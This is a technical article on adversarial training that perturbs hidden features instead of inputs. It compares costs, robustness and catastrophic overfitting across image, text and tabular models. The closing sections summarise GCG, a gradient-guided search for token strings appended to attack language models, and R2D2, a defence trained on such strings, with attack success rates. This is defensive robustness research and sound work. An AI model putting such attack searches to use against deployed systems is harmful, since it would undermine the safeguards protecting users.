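# Adversarial training with perturbed features instead of perturbed inputs: cost, protection and use across images, text and tables

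## What does it mean to perturb a model's features instead of its inputs?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model robust by training it on perturbations that raise its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is, as much as possible within a set limit. Usually the developer perturbs the data by slightly changing the pixels of an image, the words of a text or the entries of a table. A less common variant instead perturbs the model's features, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists uses of the general method in medical image segmentation, autonomous driving and anomaly detection.

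Developers use adversarial training for two reasons. The first is robustness to attack, which means the model should still answer correctly when someone has tampered with its input. The second is better accuracy on ordinary data. For this purpose, the perturbation acts as a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting accidental patterns in its training set. The same training code can serve either purpose, but success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

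### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a hardly visible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They called such images adversarial examples and found one for every image they tried in every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly under adversarial distortions about a sixteenth that size.

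*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to the way networks sum their inputs. A unit in a network multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If every input shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that pushes the sum the wrong way, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$. With hundreds or thousands of pixels, negligible changes to each one add up to a large change in the sum.

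The running example is a small classifier from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It classifies 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first convolutional layer slides 32 small filters over the image, and the second slides 64 over the first layer's output. After each of these layers, a pooling step halves the width and height. A layer of 1,024 units follows, and then ten scores, one per digit. After ordinary training, the network classifies 99.2% of test images correctly. A one-step attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cuts that to 6.4%.

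The figure of 0.3 is the perturbation radius, and it has no meaning without a norm, the rule for measuring size. Here the norm is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single pixel. The $\ell_2$ norm, also common, measures the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $L$ for the loss, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Adversarial training then aims at

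$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The inner maximisation searches for the permitted version of each training example with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on those versions. If even the true maximum loss is small, no permitted perturbation can fool the model on that example. In practice nobody computes the true maximum for a deep network, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how close the search gets to it.

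Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the cheapest common search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves each pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ that way. If the loss were exactly linear around $x$, no permitted perturbation would do more damage. Real networks bend, and projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for this by taking several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient at each:

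$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the permitted radius whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues trained the digit classifier against 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point, and each step needs a forward and backward pass through the entire network. The trained model scored 98.8% on clean images, 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under their hardest attack, 100 PGD steps with 20 random restarts. Because accuracy differs between attacks, as the last two numbers show, a robust accuracy needs to be reported with the attack used to measure it.

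### Moving the perturbation inside the network

Any layered network splits into an encoder $f$, the part below some chosen layer, and a head $g$, the part above it, so that the output is $g(f(x))$. Cut the digit classifier after its second pooling step. If the convolutions preserve width and height, the encoder turns 784 pixels into 64 grids of 7 by 7, or 3,136 features, and the head turns those into ten scores. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, set the two objectives side by side in this notation. With the perturbation in the input,

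$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big),$$

and with the perturbation in the features,

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The formula changes only in where the perturbation $\delta_i$ is added. In the input version, $\delta_i$ has 784 components and is added to the image, so it passes through every layer. In the feature version, the encoder processes the clean image, a $\delta_i$ with 3,136 components is added to the resulting features, and only the head processes the sum. FGSM and PGD work the same way, except that they use the gradient with respect to the features. The outer minimisation still trains both the encoder and the head, unless the developer has frozen the encoder.

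Every change to an image produces some change in its features, namely $f(x+\delta) - f(x)$, but many changes in the features correspond to no image. For example, the digit classifier's units output zero or a positive number, so no image yields a negative feature, yet $f(x)+\delta$ can easily be negative. Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed features to the range that occurs in the current batch of data, to limit irrelevant values. They do not want to rule out unreachable features altogether, because they hope that training on them repairs failures for which nobody has yet found an input.

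The radius is also harder to interpret for features than for pixels. All pixels share a scale, so a limit of 0.3 means the same for each, whereas one feature may vary a hundred times as much as another. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) deals with this by setting the radius relative to the features. Its classifier works on two blocks of numbers that represent a text, and the radius for each block is 25% of that block's mean absolute value. Training adds a random offset and a single FGSM step to the representation of each malicious text. Casper and colleagues also tried a normalised distance and found no clear difference from the plain norm.

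The perturbation can also be applied at different layers. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (Park and Lee, 2021) allows it at any subset of layers, counting the input as layer 0. Input-space training is then the special case that perturbs only layer 0, while Park and Lee's own method perturbs the input and two hidden layers together. Language models are usually perturbed at the embedding layer, where each word piece becomes a vector, because a word itself can't be changed by a small step along a gradient.

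Perturbing features is a training method, and it doesn't assume that an attacker can change the model's internals. Casper and colleagues use it to defend against threats that arrive through the input, and they state that resistance to perturbed features is not their goal. A model that withstands every perturbation of its features within some radius may still fail on altered images. Finding out whether it does requires either an argument about the encoder or an attack on the images.

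### Two other meanings of "feature space"

Papers use the same phrase for at least two other procedures. One works with a generative model, which produces images from a short list of numbers called a latent code. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, encode an image as a code $z$, perturb the code and decode the result back into an image before classifying it:

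$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\big(f(\operatorname{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big),$$

where $f$ is now the whole classifier and $\operatorname{dec}$ the decoder. The resulting images look like plausible data, such as an 8 without its tail, where pixel perturbations look like noise. Training on them improved accuracy on clean images. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) reports a similar benefit for a detector of AI-generated images: perturbing the generator's initial latent code helped the detector generalise considerably more than FGSM or PGD on pixels did. But the classifier still starts from an image and runs from its lowest layer, with a decoder added in front, so the procedure offers no obvious saving over perturbing pixels.

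The remaining meaning of "feature space" comes from security. A malware detector often works from a table of hand-engineered columns, such as which permissions an app requests, and a fraud detector from columns such as the amount of a payment. These columns make up the feature space, while the actual apps or payments make up the "problem space". In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain why it is hard to get from features back to a real app. The program that turns an app into a row of numbers is typically neither invertible nor differentiable, so an attacker who knows which numbers would evade the detector still has to build a working app that produces them. Building it also changes other columns, which they call side-effect features. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) cites the same obstacles as reasons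 to generate adversarial malware directly as programs.

| What "feature space" means | What changes | What runs afterwards | Is there a real object behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations | the encoder's output $f(x)$ | the head only | often not |
| Latent code of a generator | the code $z$ | the decoder, then the whole classifier | an image, by construction |
| Hand-engineered columns | the row of numbers that enters the model | the whole classifier | only if someone can build it |

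When a model takes hand-engineered columns as input, perturbing them is an input-space perturbation, whatever the paper calls it. The label matters when comparing results, because a paper on "feature-space" malware attacks and one on perturbed hidden layers may share a word in their titles but study different things.

### The first experiments with hidden layers

Perturbing hidden layers is as old as adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units on a continually refreshed pool of adversarial examples. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The improvement appeared only when they generated adversarial examples for the output of each layer and trained the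 layers above on them. Examples for the higher layers "seemed to be significantly more useful" than those for the input. They presented this as an initial observation and left a systematic comparison to later work.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether it is better to perturb the input, the hidden layers or both. They called the results "inconsistent" and explained the differences by the type of unit in the network. The 2013 result came from sigmoid units, whose output cannot exceed 1. In networks with unbounded units, training drove the activations up until a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, so perturbing the input usually worked better. In a model with saturating units, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input.

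They also tried rotating the vector of hidden activations instead of adding to it, because the change a rotation makes grows with the activations. Networks of maxout units, whose activations are unbounded, trained successfully this way, but the regularising effect was much weaker than that of additive perturbations of the input. Perturbing the last hidden layer worked badly in every case. Only a single linear layer with its output function sits above it, which lacks the capacity to learn resistance to the perturbations, so the model underfits. Their best runs with hidden-layer perturbations did not perturb that layer.

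The 2014 paper therefore favors perturbing the input, with some qualifications, but the evidence is thin because the passage gives no error rates for any of the hidden-layer runs. Error rates are available for input perturbations. A large maxout network had an average test error of 0.782% with adversarial training and 1.14% without it, and its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Robustness and clean accuracy pull apart

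Accuracy and robustness improved together in those digit experiments, but they often conflict on harder data. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a model must give up some ordinary accuracy to become robust, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. Relative to ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, the robust models lost an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points of clean accuracy across four benchmark settings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most robust model scored 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The best ordinary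 model scored 99.5% on the clean images.

Adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that training only on PGD images cut one network's clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 81.7% to 78.2%. But training on a mix of clean and adversarial images, with separate normalisation statistics for each kind, raised a larger network's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%. They perturbed pixels, so the accuracy benefit is not limited to perturbing features.

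In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017) made the comparison that the early papers had left open. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM perturbations of the input and another with FGSM perturbations of the hidden layers, then tested both on images perturbed with FGSM at increasing radii.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.04 | Radius 0.1 |
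|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| FGSM on the input | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| FGSM on hidden layers | 90.9% | 87.79% | 83.85% | 69.92% |

Hidden-layer training gave the best clean accuracy and the best accuracy under the weakest attack, but it fell seven points behind at the largest radius. In a related test, clean accuracy rose from 89.5% to 91.3% as the researchers perturbed more layers, starting from the lowest. They interpreted this as support for the 2013 remark about higher layers, but the depth and number of perturbed layers increased together, so the test can't separate their effects.

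The evidence for gains in clean accuracy is stronger than the evidence for robustness, which comes from a one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues warned in the same year that tests with FGSM alone are not fully reliable. Networks they trained on FGSM images at a large radius showed no robustness to PGD.

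## Why is it expensive to find adversarial perturbations in the input space?

Training the digit classifier against 40 PGD steps takes 41 passes through the network for each batch of images, one for each step and one to update the weights. Ordinary training takes only the pass that updates the weights. These passes take up most of the training time, so counting them predicts it fairly well.

### Counting passes

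A pass through the network has a forward half, which computes the loss, and a backward half, which applies the chain rule from the loss down through the layers to obtain gradients. An attack step needs the gradient with respect to the pixels, which lie below the first layer, so the backward half has to cross every layer. An attack step therefore takes about as much computation as a weight update. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that training with $K$-step PGD takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Seven steps need about 8 passes, and FGSM, which takes a single step, needs about 2.

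The steps can't run in parallel, because each starts from the image that the previous one produced. The developer also can't find the perturbations once and store them, because the weights change after every batch, and the worst perturbation changes with them.

By this count, training with PGD-7 should take 4 times as long as training with FGSM. Park and Lee timed both on CIFAR-10 as baselines for their hidden-layer method. Over 30 epochs (runs through the training set), PGD-7 took 383.2 minutes and FGSM took 100.5, a ratio of 3.81. These times fit 47 minutes per pass plus about 6 minutes that do not depend on the number of passes, which would explain why the ratio is slightly below 4.

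*You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a second set of timings. Ordinary training of the larger network in the paper took 233 minutes. PGD training took 1,134 minutes with 3 steps, 1,574 with 5 and 2,713 with 10, so each extra step added 220 to 228 minutes, almost as long as a complete ordinary training run.

Training with fewer steps saves time but makes the model less robust. When Zhang and colleagues attacked digit classifiers with 40 PGD steps, a model trained with 5 steps classified 42.39% of the images correctly, one trained with 10 steps 77.00%, and one trained with 40 steps 96.56%. The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10, where models trained with 3, 5 and 10 steps scored 39.18%, 43.85% and 47.04% under a 20-step attack. One likely reason is that the perturbation radius for the digits, 0.3, is almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, so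 the search has to cover a greater distance.

Adversarial training on ImageNet required more computing power than most researchers had. Shafahi and colleagues cite a model trained against 30-step attacks on 128 GPUs, which took 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

### Four ways to save passes

Free adversarial training, a method from Shafahi and colleagues, saves time by using each backward pass both to update the weights and to move the perturbation one step. The backward pass that updates the weights already reaches the first layer, so one more application of the chain rule gives the gradient for the pixels. To give each image several steps, the method trains on the same batch $m$ times in a row and divides the number of epochs by $m$, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. With $m = 8$ on CIFAR-10, training took 785 minutes, compared with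 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for PGD-7 adversarial training. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.82%, compared with 45.84% for the PGD-7 model.

A network that repeats each batch eight times in free training sees a new batch only an eighth as often. Clean accuracy fell from 91.45% with two repeats to 83.94% with ten. Robustness was also lower on ImageNet, where free training kept 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while training with 2-step PGD kept 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long. Park and Lee ran free training for 72 epochs, against 30 for the other methods, to get comparable results. Free training makes one pass over the data per epoch and FGSM makes two, so free training should have taken 1.2 times as long as FGSM (72 passes against 60), and the measured ratio was 1.19. Free training is still used, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

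Fast adversarial training, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) proposed in *Fast is better than free*, keeps the two passes of FGSM but takes its single step from a random point inside the permitted radius instead of from the clean image. They reported robustness similar to that of PGD training. The method doesn't recompute the gradient as the perturbation changes, so it depends on one gradient being a good guide across the whole radius. Park and Lee reproduced the published robustness with the original settings, but the model lost it when they extended training to 30 epochs.

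**Confining most steps to the first layer.** Take the first layer alone as the encoder $f$ and everything above it as the head $g$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the perturbation is a product of two factors,

$$\nabla_\delta L = J_f(x+\delta)^{\top} p, \qquad p = \nabla_h L(g(h), y)\Big|_{h=f(x+\delta)},$$

where $J_f$ holds the derivatives of the first layer. Computing $p$ takes a full pass, whereas $J_f$ involves only one layer. YOPO, short for "You Only Propagate Once", computes $p$, holds it fixed for $n$ cheap steps through the first layer, and repeats this $m$ times. The version called YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 attack steps with 5 full passes. The perturbation itself stays in the pixels.

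YOPO's gradient is less accurate because $p$ goes out of date as the image changes. It would stay correct only if all the layers above the first behaved linearly over that range of changes. The approximation did no visible harm in tests by Zhang and colleagues. YOPO-5-3 scored 47.98% under 20-step PGD after 476 minutes of training, while PGD-10 scored 47.04% after 2,713 minutes. Halving the number of passes explains only part of that speed-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to faster convergence, since every full pass also contributes to the weight update.

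In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) move the search for perturbations out of the main training run with their Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA). They first train a separate generator network to turn an image into a perturbation that raises a classifier's loss. They give this classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch so that the generator can't specialise in one model's weaknesses. Then they freeze the generator and use it to perturb the real classifier's training images, which takes one forward pass through the generator.

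The drawback is that the perturbations no longer follow the weaknesses of the model in training. UAA on its own reached 25.06% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Combined with two ordinary augmentations, one that erases random patches and one that mixes distorted copies of an image, it reached 48.83% in just under 7 hours, while PGD training reached 68.00% in 10 hours 43 minutes. UAA had the higher clean accuracy, at 92.29% against 78.54%. The robustness figures need some caution, because the PGD-trained model scored only 48.95% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack, so the two attacks probably had different settings. Wang and colleagues report no result under AutoAttack.

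Park and Lee compared the other three shortcuts on CIFAR-10 with one network architecture:

| Training | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 383.2 | 84.86% | 48.65% |
| Free, 8 repeats | 119.4 | 76.57% | 41.02% |
| YOPO-5-3 | 62.5 | 82.35% | 32.79% |
| FGSM | 100.5 | 87.42% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 99.7 | 90.76% | 0.44% |

None of the shortcuts matched PGD-7 here. YOPO's time is hard to reconcile with five full passes per batch, so its run may have differed from the others in a way that also lowered its score.

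### Catastrophic overfitting

The last two rows of the table show catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues identified in 2020. Partway through single-step training, the model's accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero, though it still classifies FGSM images correctly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded this in a network trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and a rerun with frequent checkpoints showed that the drop took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% around the same time, so a developer who watched only the usual training figures would have seen nothing wrong.

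The collapse has to do with the shape of the loss around each image. Let $s$ be the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss bends. After a move of size $\alpha$ per pixel, the loss is approximately

$$L(x+\alpha s) \approx L(x) + \alpha \,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 \, s^{\top} H s.$$

If the loss is locally linear, the last term vanishes and the full FGSM step is the right one. If the surface instead bends downwards, with $s^{\top} H s = -c$, the loss peaks at $\alpha^* = \|\nabla_x L\|_1 / c$ and returns to its starting value at $2\alpha^*$. With a peak at 3/255 and a radius of 8/255, FGSM steps past the peak and produces an image that is easier to classify than the original. PGD with steps of 2/255 would reverse direction after passing the peak and stay near it.

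Training can then make the bend worse. The weight update lowers the loss at the point FGSM reached, but not necessarily everywhere in between. Once FGSM produces only easy images, the updates contain almost no information about the hard ones, so the peak remains. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a collapsed model by testing it with FGSM at many radii. The model's accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255.

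Linearity declines before robustness does, which supports the view that losing it causes the collapse. On a linear surface, the gradient is the same before and after the attack step, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1. Teymourian and colleagues saw this cosine begin to fall at batch 3,775 of a training run, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Pan found that the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell.

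Interventions provide better evidence than timing. One remedy adds a penalty when the gradients at neighbouring points differ, which pushes the loss back towards linearity. In tests by Park and Lee, FGSM training with this penalty reached 46.22% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with zero for plain FGSM. But it took 297.9 minutes, three times as long as plain FGSM, which used up most of the time that FGSM saves. Shortening the FGSM step to nine tenths of the radius didn't help on its own, and accuracy under a 50-step attack was 3.09%.

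A curved loss surface explains why the single step fails, but it doesn't fully explain why training never recovers. Pan moved in a straight line from the running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the collapsed weights back towards the robust ones.

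Other researchers describe the collapse in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the model almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model reacts to a hidden trigger. Both accounts are compatible with a failed search for perturbations, but researchers still disagree about what starts the bending.

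### How good is fast training now?

In 2026 the best single-step methods come close to multi-step training on the standard image benchmarks, and sometimes surpass it. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them all on the same schedule, without extra data and with one architecture per dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for four of these methods and for Pan's later method. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder image sets with 100 and 200 classes.

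| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 |
| LIET (single-step) | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 |
| NuAT (single-step) | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 |
| Pan's guarded training | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | 63 |

PGD without averaged weights scored only 44.33% on CIFAR-10, but the single-step methods use averaging too, so the fair comparison is with the averaged version. LIET scores half a percentage point lower than that version and takes almost two thirds less time. The benchmark also makes unstable methods look better, because Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. Plain FGSM scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 under that rule, whereas the final model in Park and Lee's test scored zero.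 Even so, FGSM from a random start had a standard deviation of 5.33 points between runs, and NuAT, the best published single-step method on CIFAR-10, did badly on the two harder datasets.

Pan's method repairs collapses after they happen. It measures accuracy under PGD after every epoch and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none of the four runs with it did. Pan calculates that zero collapses in four runs is still consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

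Success on these benchmarks doesn't carry over reliably to other images. N-FGSM, which starts from stronger random noise, scored 47.77% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, but Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% for it on PathMNIST, a set of medical images. Their own method, SORA, which estimates how strongly the loss bends and shortens the step accordingly, reached 35.54%. They searched for settings that would make the older methods work well on both PathMNIST and the standard sets, but found none. Such searches multiply the number of training runs, which can cancel the computation saved in each run.

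Given these results, feature-space methods should also be compared with single-step training in the input space. Single-step training is faster than PGD too, so being faster than PGD is little evidence for perturbing features.

### Words and table entries

All the methods above rely on the fact that a small step along the gradient turns an image into another valid image. At worst, a pixel leaves its permitted range, and the projection clips that pixel's value back into range. Text and tables lack this property, which makes the search harder, apart from the number of passes it takes.

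When a gradient step moves a word's vector, there is usually no word at the new position, so an attack on the text itself has to choose among actual replacements. A 20-word sentence with 10 possible substitutes for each word has $11^{20}$ versions, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$. The search can test far fewer by changing one word at a time and keeping the most damaging change. Each round then takes 200 forward passes, one for each candidate, compared with the 7 forward and backward passes of PGD-7. A single pass through a large language model already takes a lot of computation, so repeating this search for every training example adds a heavy computational load.

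Gradients can shorten the list of candidates by predicting which substitutions will raise the loss most. The prediction is based on a linear approximation of the loss between the old word and the new one, and two words may lie much further apart than a PGD step, so the search still has to test the most promising candidates. It also has to preserve the text's meaning. If a substitution turns a favourable film review into an unfavourable one, the original label is wrong, and training on the pair teaches the model a mistake. For images, limiting the radius usually prevents this, since a change of 8/255 per pixel rarely alters what a picture shows, but text has no equally simple measure.

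Tables combine whole numbers, continuous amounts and categories, often with rules that connect them. For example, a loan application may list the applicant's age in years, employment status, monthly income and yearly income. A gradient step might produce a record that no applicant could submit, with an age of 34.3, a status that is 0.7 "employed" and 0.3 "retired", and a yearly income that no longer equals twelve times the monthly one. An attacker may also be unable to change some columns, such as the age.

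Rounding the age and picking the likelier category corrects the data types but not the relations between columns. Restoring those relations means finding the nearest record that satisfies all the rules, which is again a combinatorial search because some columns hold categories or whole numbers. The repair can also undo the attack. If the gradient step raised the loss mainly by breaking the link between the two incomes, the corrected record may be no harder to classify than the original. Some attacks respect these constraints, but they have to enforce the rules during the search or check them afterwards, and adversarial training repeats that work for every record in every epoch.

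## Where do the savings come from, and what new choices appear?

Perturbing features can avoid some of this work in four ways. Attack steps may run through only part of the network. A backward pass that training already needs may supply the gradient for a hidden layer. In text, gradient steps can replace a search through words. For some simple heads, a formula gives the worst perturbation without a search. A given method may benefit from only one of these, and the savings differ greatly in size.

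### Attack steps that skip the encoder

Suppose a fraction $r$ of the computation in a full pass takes place in the head, above the perturbed layer. For each batch, the encoder first processes the clean data once. Each attack step then runs forward and backward through the head alone, at a cost of $r$ passes. Finally, the weight update sends the perturbed features forward through the head and carries gradients back through the head and the encoder. The clean features haven't changed in the meantime, so the encoder doesn't have to run forward again, and its single run and the update together make up one ordinary pass. With $K$ attack steps the totals are

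$$C_{\text{features}} = 1 + Kr, \qquad C_{\text{input}} = 1 + K.$$

With seven steps and a quarter of the computation in the head, that is 2.75 passes instead of 8.

The digit classifier, cut after its second pooling step, comes close to that share. If its filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, one image takes about 13.9 million multiplications, 10.7 million in the two convolutional layers and 3.2 million in the head. So $r$ is 0.23, and training against 40 steps takes the equivalent of about 10.3 passes instead of 41. The share has to be calculated from multiplications rather than weights, because the head holds 98% of this network's weights, but a convolution applies each of its few weights at hundreds of positions.

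| Where the perturbation goes | 1 step | 7 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 8 | 41 |
| Hidden layer, $r = 0.5$ | 1.5 | 4.5 | 21 |
| Hidden layer, $r = 0.25$ | 1.25 | 2.75 | 11 |
| Hidden layer, $r = 0.25$, frozen encoder with stored features | 0.5 | 2 | 10.25 |

The number of steps matters as much as the layer. Seven steps on features at $r = 0.25$ take more computation than a single step on the input, so a feature-space method that needs several steps is no faster than the fast input-space methods. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020), an early attempt at feature-space training, used 400 optimisation steps, a number chosen because of limited computing power. Even at $r = 0.25$, 400 steps would take 101 passes.

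The last row of the table applies when the encoder is frozen. Its output for each training example doesn't change, so the developer can compute the features once, store them and train only the head. After one forward run of the encoder over the dataset, the compute per batch falls to $r(1+K)$. The detector in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* uses a frozen text encoder to turn each of 24,665 training examples into 2,048 numbers. Adversarial training attacks and updates only the head, which has about 560,000 weights.

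Storing features has drawbacks. The digit classifier's 3,136 features for each of 60,000 training images take about 750 megabytes at four bytes per number, while the images take 47. Image training also usually crops and flips pictures at random, and each new version has different features, so the stored ones can't be reused for it. A frozen encoder also can't learn to dampen changes in the input, so the head has to handle whatever the encoder passes on.

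An encoder can still change during training when most of the model's weights are frozen. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes training that keeps a language model's original weights fixed and updates only small added matrices, about 2.1% of the parameters. Those matrices are in every layer, including the layers below the perturbation, so the features change during training and stored copies would go out of date.

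The saving per step almost disappears at the embedding layer, where $r$ is close to 1 because only a table lookup lies below it. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) count the operations in language models used as classifiers. For a model with $N$ weights, a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per word piece, the gradients for the features another $2N$ and the gradients for the weights $2N$ more. An attack step doesn't need the weight gradients, so it takes two thirds as many operations as a training pass. This narrows the gap in the seven-step example a little, to 2.17 passes against 5.67.

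For Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 32 layers, He and colleagues report 184.5 trillion operations per training example when the perturbation goes into the embeddings and 167.0 trillion when it goes into layer 4. But the embedding method took ten attack steps and the hidden-layer method took eight. With eight steps each, their formulas give about 154 trillion for the embedding method, fewer than for the hidden-layer method, partly because the embedding method updates a small set of added weights while the hidden-layer method updates the entire model. In the attack steps alone, moving the perturbation to layer 4 saves 8% of the operations. The saving is so small partly because they count a forward run through the whole model in each step. Starting the forward run at layer 4 as well would raise the saving to about 16%.

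Measured times don't quite match these counts. When both methods used eight steps, hidden-layer training took 18% less time than embedding training on one smaller model and 25% less on another. The two implementations also differ in other ways, so these timings don't isolate the effect of changing the perturbed layer.

He and colleagues also reduce the computation in the attack steps without changing where the perturbation is applied. They remove a quarter of the neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks, use this reduced copy to find perturbations, and train the full model on them. On one small model, this cut total computation by a fifth, while the success rate of a later attack on the text rose from 26% to 33%. When they removed half the neurons, the success rate rose to 89%, because perturbations found on the reduced copy no longer worked well on the full model.

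### Savings that do not depend on depth

The backward pass in ordinary training already computes a gradient for every hidden layer. Li (2026) notes in *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* that the first attack step requires exactly this gradient.

A developer who trains on both clean and perturbed features can use the gradient from the clean run for an FGSM step, then run the perturbed features through the head. The gradients from the two runs add up at the perturbed layer and go back through the encoder together. The total is $1 + r$ passes, compared with 2 for the same scheme at the input. One backward pass can also supply gradients for several layers, as in Park and Lee's method. Only the first step can reuse the clean run's gradient, because the gradient changes when the perturbation changes. Reusing gradients also works for pixels, as free adversarial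 training shows.

Replacing a search through words saves far more computation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a common attack on language models, uses this kind of gradient-guided search to choose a string of word pieces that it appends to the text. In the version He and colleagues used, each round runs 128 candidates through the model. By their operation counts, a round takes as much computation as 65 gradient steps on the embeddings.

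R2D2 trains on a pool of texts found by GCG. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 3,750 trillion operations per training example, 20 times as many as embedding perturbation, a continuous method. On two smaller models, it took four to five times as many. GCG's search made up more than 97% of R2D2's computation, so the ratio depends heavily on how many training examples share each search.

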